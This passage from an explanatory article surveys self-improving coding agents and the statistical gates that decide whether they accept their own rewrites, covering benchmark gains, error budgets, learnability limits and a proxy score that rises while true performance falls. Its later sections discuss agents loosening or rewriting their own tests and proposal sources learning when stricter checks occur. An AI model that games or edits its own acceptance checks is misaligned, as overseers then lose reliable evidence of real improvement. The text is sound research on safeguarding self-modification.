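The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will be better at editing itself. They tested this indirectly by having the original agent make all the edits. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, so the later agents' edits seem to have been more useful than the original agent's.

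### How much of the gain is real?

SWE-bench is an imperfect test of these agents because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is so widely used that language models have probably seen it in training. A model might therefore solve some tasks partly from memory. Both agents used the same model, so memory alone would not explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent, but better tools might help a model use what it remembers.

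The system also improved on Polyglot, a less common benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the first agent scored 14.0 percent and the best agent scored 38.0 percent. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2 and 30.7 percent, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. A drop like this is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner probably scored well partly through luck.

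The rest of the gain carried over when the model or the benchmark changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5 percent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5 percent of tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent.

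### Later systems

An agent with a low score may still have excellent descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore combines each agent's results with those of its descendants. Suppose an agent has solved 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants have solved 50 of 80. Together they have 54 successes and 36 failures. The system then draws a random number for each agent, and the agent with the highest number produces the next offspring. This agent's draw has an average of (54 + 1)/(90 + 2), or about 0.60. If the system counted only the agent's own results, the average would be 5/12, or about 0.42.

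*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time, and that attempt may have failed for reasons peculiar to its task. The new agent can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. This method raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent without changing the model. The same code scored 96.9 percent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

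In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) ran no benchmark tasks during the search. Their agent writes several alternative modifications to the same version of its code. Simple programs check that each modified agent starts up and has the necessary parts. The agent then reads the modifications, works out which ones overlap or conflict, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones.

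On 60 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, this raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7 and 88.3 percent, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. The three systems' scores differ by fewer than two tasks out of 60. When Ren and colleagues removed the simple checks, performance collapsed. Their gate requires only working code and the model's own judgment of which changes belong together, not a proof or a good test result. That judgment was good enough here, but it isn't guaranteed to be right.

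Gains have been smaller where researchers set some tasks aside until the end. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) used one group of tasks to learn which edits tend to help, a second to choose among agents and a third only for the final score. On the third group of Polyglot tasks, average scores over twelve runs per model rose from 57.4 to 65.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 22.0 to 28.4 percent with GPT-4o. The experiments also differed from those of Liu and colleagues in their models, starting code and length of search, so the separate tasks may not fully explain the smaller gains.

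The unchanged model also limits how much an agent can gain from better code. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a model rewrote the software through which it played text-based games. It gained 39.3 points on one moderately difficult game but nothing on the hardest, which was beyond the model's ability. Zhou also cites work showing that such searches for better code may do no better than letting the original agent use more computation on each task.

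### An error budget for endless updates

None of these systems limits its chance of ever accepting a bad change. Even a careful test at each step would not be enough. If a useless rewrite has a 5 percent chance of passing, an agent that tests 20 useless rewrites has a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one.

Wu and colleagues solve this by fixing the total risk in advance and dividing it among all future attempts. With a total of 5 percent, the test for attempt k may have at most a 5%/[k(k + 1)] chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current agent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, because

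1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1).

The first n shares add up to 5% × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], because all the terms between the first and last cancel. The chance of making at least one of several mistakes is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. So the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most 5%, even over infinitely many attempts.

One way to run the tests is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Each time the current agent and the candidate attempt the same task, she stakes a fixed fraction of her money on the candidate. If the candidate is no better on average, her bets are at best fair, and her chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore accept the first candidate if she reaches $40, however many comparisons that takes. Later attempts have smaller shares of the budget and so require larger sums:

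| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Total so far | Sum the gambler must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | $40 |
| 2 | 0.833% | 3.333% | $120 |
| 3 | 0.417% | 3.75% | $240 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.545% | $2,200 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | $202,000 |

The guarantee is that there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted change raises the score. It holds only if the agent settles on a candidate before collecting the data for its test and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. The scoring method must stay the same throughout, and the agent must not be able to rewrite the test, the data or the record of how much of the budget it has used. This guarantee is weaker than the Gödel machine's, which also compares each rewrite with waiting for a better one.

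Tests this strict also reject many real improvements. Suppose a candidate beats the current agent in 55 percent of comparisons and loses the rest, and the agent can run at most 512 comparisons. With an allowed error of 5 percent, one of the tests that Wu and colleagues studied would accept the candidate 28.7 percent of the time. At the tenth attempt, when the allowed error is smaller, it would accept the candidate only 4.6 percent of the time, and no test that strict could accept it more than 14.6 percent of the time.

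They also prove that progress must eventually stop if each attempt can produce only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose any set of results is at most 1,000 times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that is no better than the current agent. Then the chance of accepting any candidate, however good, is at most 1,000 times its share of the budget. Because the shares add up to 5 percent, the agent can expect to accept at most 50 changes ever. To keep improving forever, it would have to keep gathering stronger evidence.

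### What the experiments showed

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program adjust its method for calculating areas under curves, with 40 proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. A gate that used only eight quick comparisons accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5 percent of runs, and the program ended up solving 75.8 percent of its tasks on average. With the error budget, the gate made no such mistake in any run and the program solved 77.7 percent, but the gate needed about nine times as many comparisons. A gate that allowed a 5 percent error on each attempt did just as well with slightly less work. When the tasks required greater precision, even the eight-comparison gate made no mistakes.

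In a set of artificial problems, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3–4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and the agents ended up worse off on average because they also rejected more of the useful changes. The budget seems most valuable where a single bad change would do serious harm.

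The last experiment did change a trained model. An image classifier was trained further at several speeds, and the gate was used to decide whether to adopt the most promising result. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the first candidate corrected 3,941 of the current classifier's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had looked slightly better in development, but it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the gate rejected it. On images not used in either decision, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. Two attempts are too few to test the 5 percent guarantee. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the evidence did not support the claimed bounds.

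### Keeping the agent learnable

An agent that keeps changing what kinds of pattern it can learn may also end up fitting its data without predicting new cases well. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that separates "yes" from "no" cases with a polynomial and may raise its degree whenever this improves the fit. With 20 different data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of answers, including the results of 20 coin tosses, so its perfect fit would give no reason to expect good predictions.

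A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points for which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Polynomials of degree at most d have a VC dimension of d + 1. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of only 1, because no such rule can answer yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one.

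Wang and colleagues prove that the set of all predictors the agent could ever reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever process generates the data. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately is not enough. A version that contains a single fixed table of answers has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can move from any table to any other, the set of all reachable tables has an infinite VC dimension.

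This danger remains even when the agent relies on proofs. In their model, the agent modifies itself only after proving that the change raises its utility, but its utility can depend on how well its predictions fit the data it already has. Each proof may be correct even as the agent moves toward predictors that fit only those data.

Their remedy is a gate with two conditions. Before looking at the test data, the designers choose a family of predictors with a limited VC dimension. They also calculate a margin ε such that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within ε of its true error. The gate accepts a change only if:

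- the new version can produce only predictors in that family;
- its measured error is lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement worth making.

Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1, and the current version has a measured error of 20 percent. A new version must then have a measured error of at most 15 percent. The current version's true error is at least 18 percent and the new version's is at most 17, so the change lowers the true error by at least 1 point.

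The margin covers the whole family at once, so the agent can reuse the same test data for every change, whereas Wu and colleagues' method needs a new sample each time. But the gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 20 percent and the family's best predictor has an error of 5 percent, the limit is 15. A more flexible family would raise this limit, but it would also increase ε unless the designers collected more test data.

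The result assumes that the data come independently from a source that never changes, which is seldom true for an agent acting in the world. Large neural networks also often predict well where theorems of this kind don't guarantee it, so an agent that breaks the limit may still do well, though without a general guarantee. The guarantee also requires that the agent either cannot loosen the gate or applies the same limit to any change in the gate itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because whatever protects the gate needs protection too.

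### A rising score and a worse agent

Even a perfect measurement can mislead the agent if it measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues showed that a gate can reliably detect improvements in a time-limited score, but their Proposition 2 describes a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

One example has six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, on which the correct output is always 1. The true score counts every correct answer, however long it takes, while the measured score counts only those that arrive within T steps. The first program, p₀, answers all six tasks correctly but waits T + 1 steps before each answer, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. After the first update, p₁ answers task 0 immediately, tasks 1 to 4 correctly but slowly, and task 5 wrongly.

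| Program | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates and is right each time about the score it measures. That score rises from 0 to 3, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. A larger sample or a stricter error budget would not help, because the measurements contain no errors. A proof about the same time-limited score would not help either. The example does not require a program that tries to outwit the gate.

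Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for ordinary updates but occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one. If the longer limit allows for the delay, p₀ scores 6 and p₃ scores 3, which exposes the loss. An agent that had kept its earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, could then return to p₀. But the same construction works for any fixed time limit, so even slower correct answers could be lost without lowering the score on the longer test. It is also unknown how quickly such losses could build up if the source of new proposals learned when the longer tests would take place.
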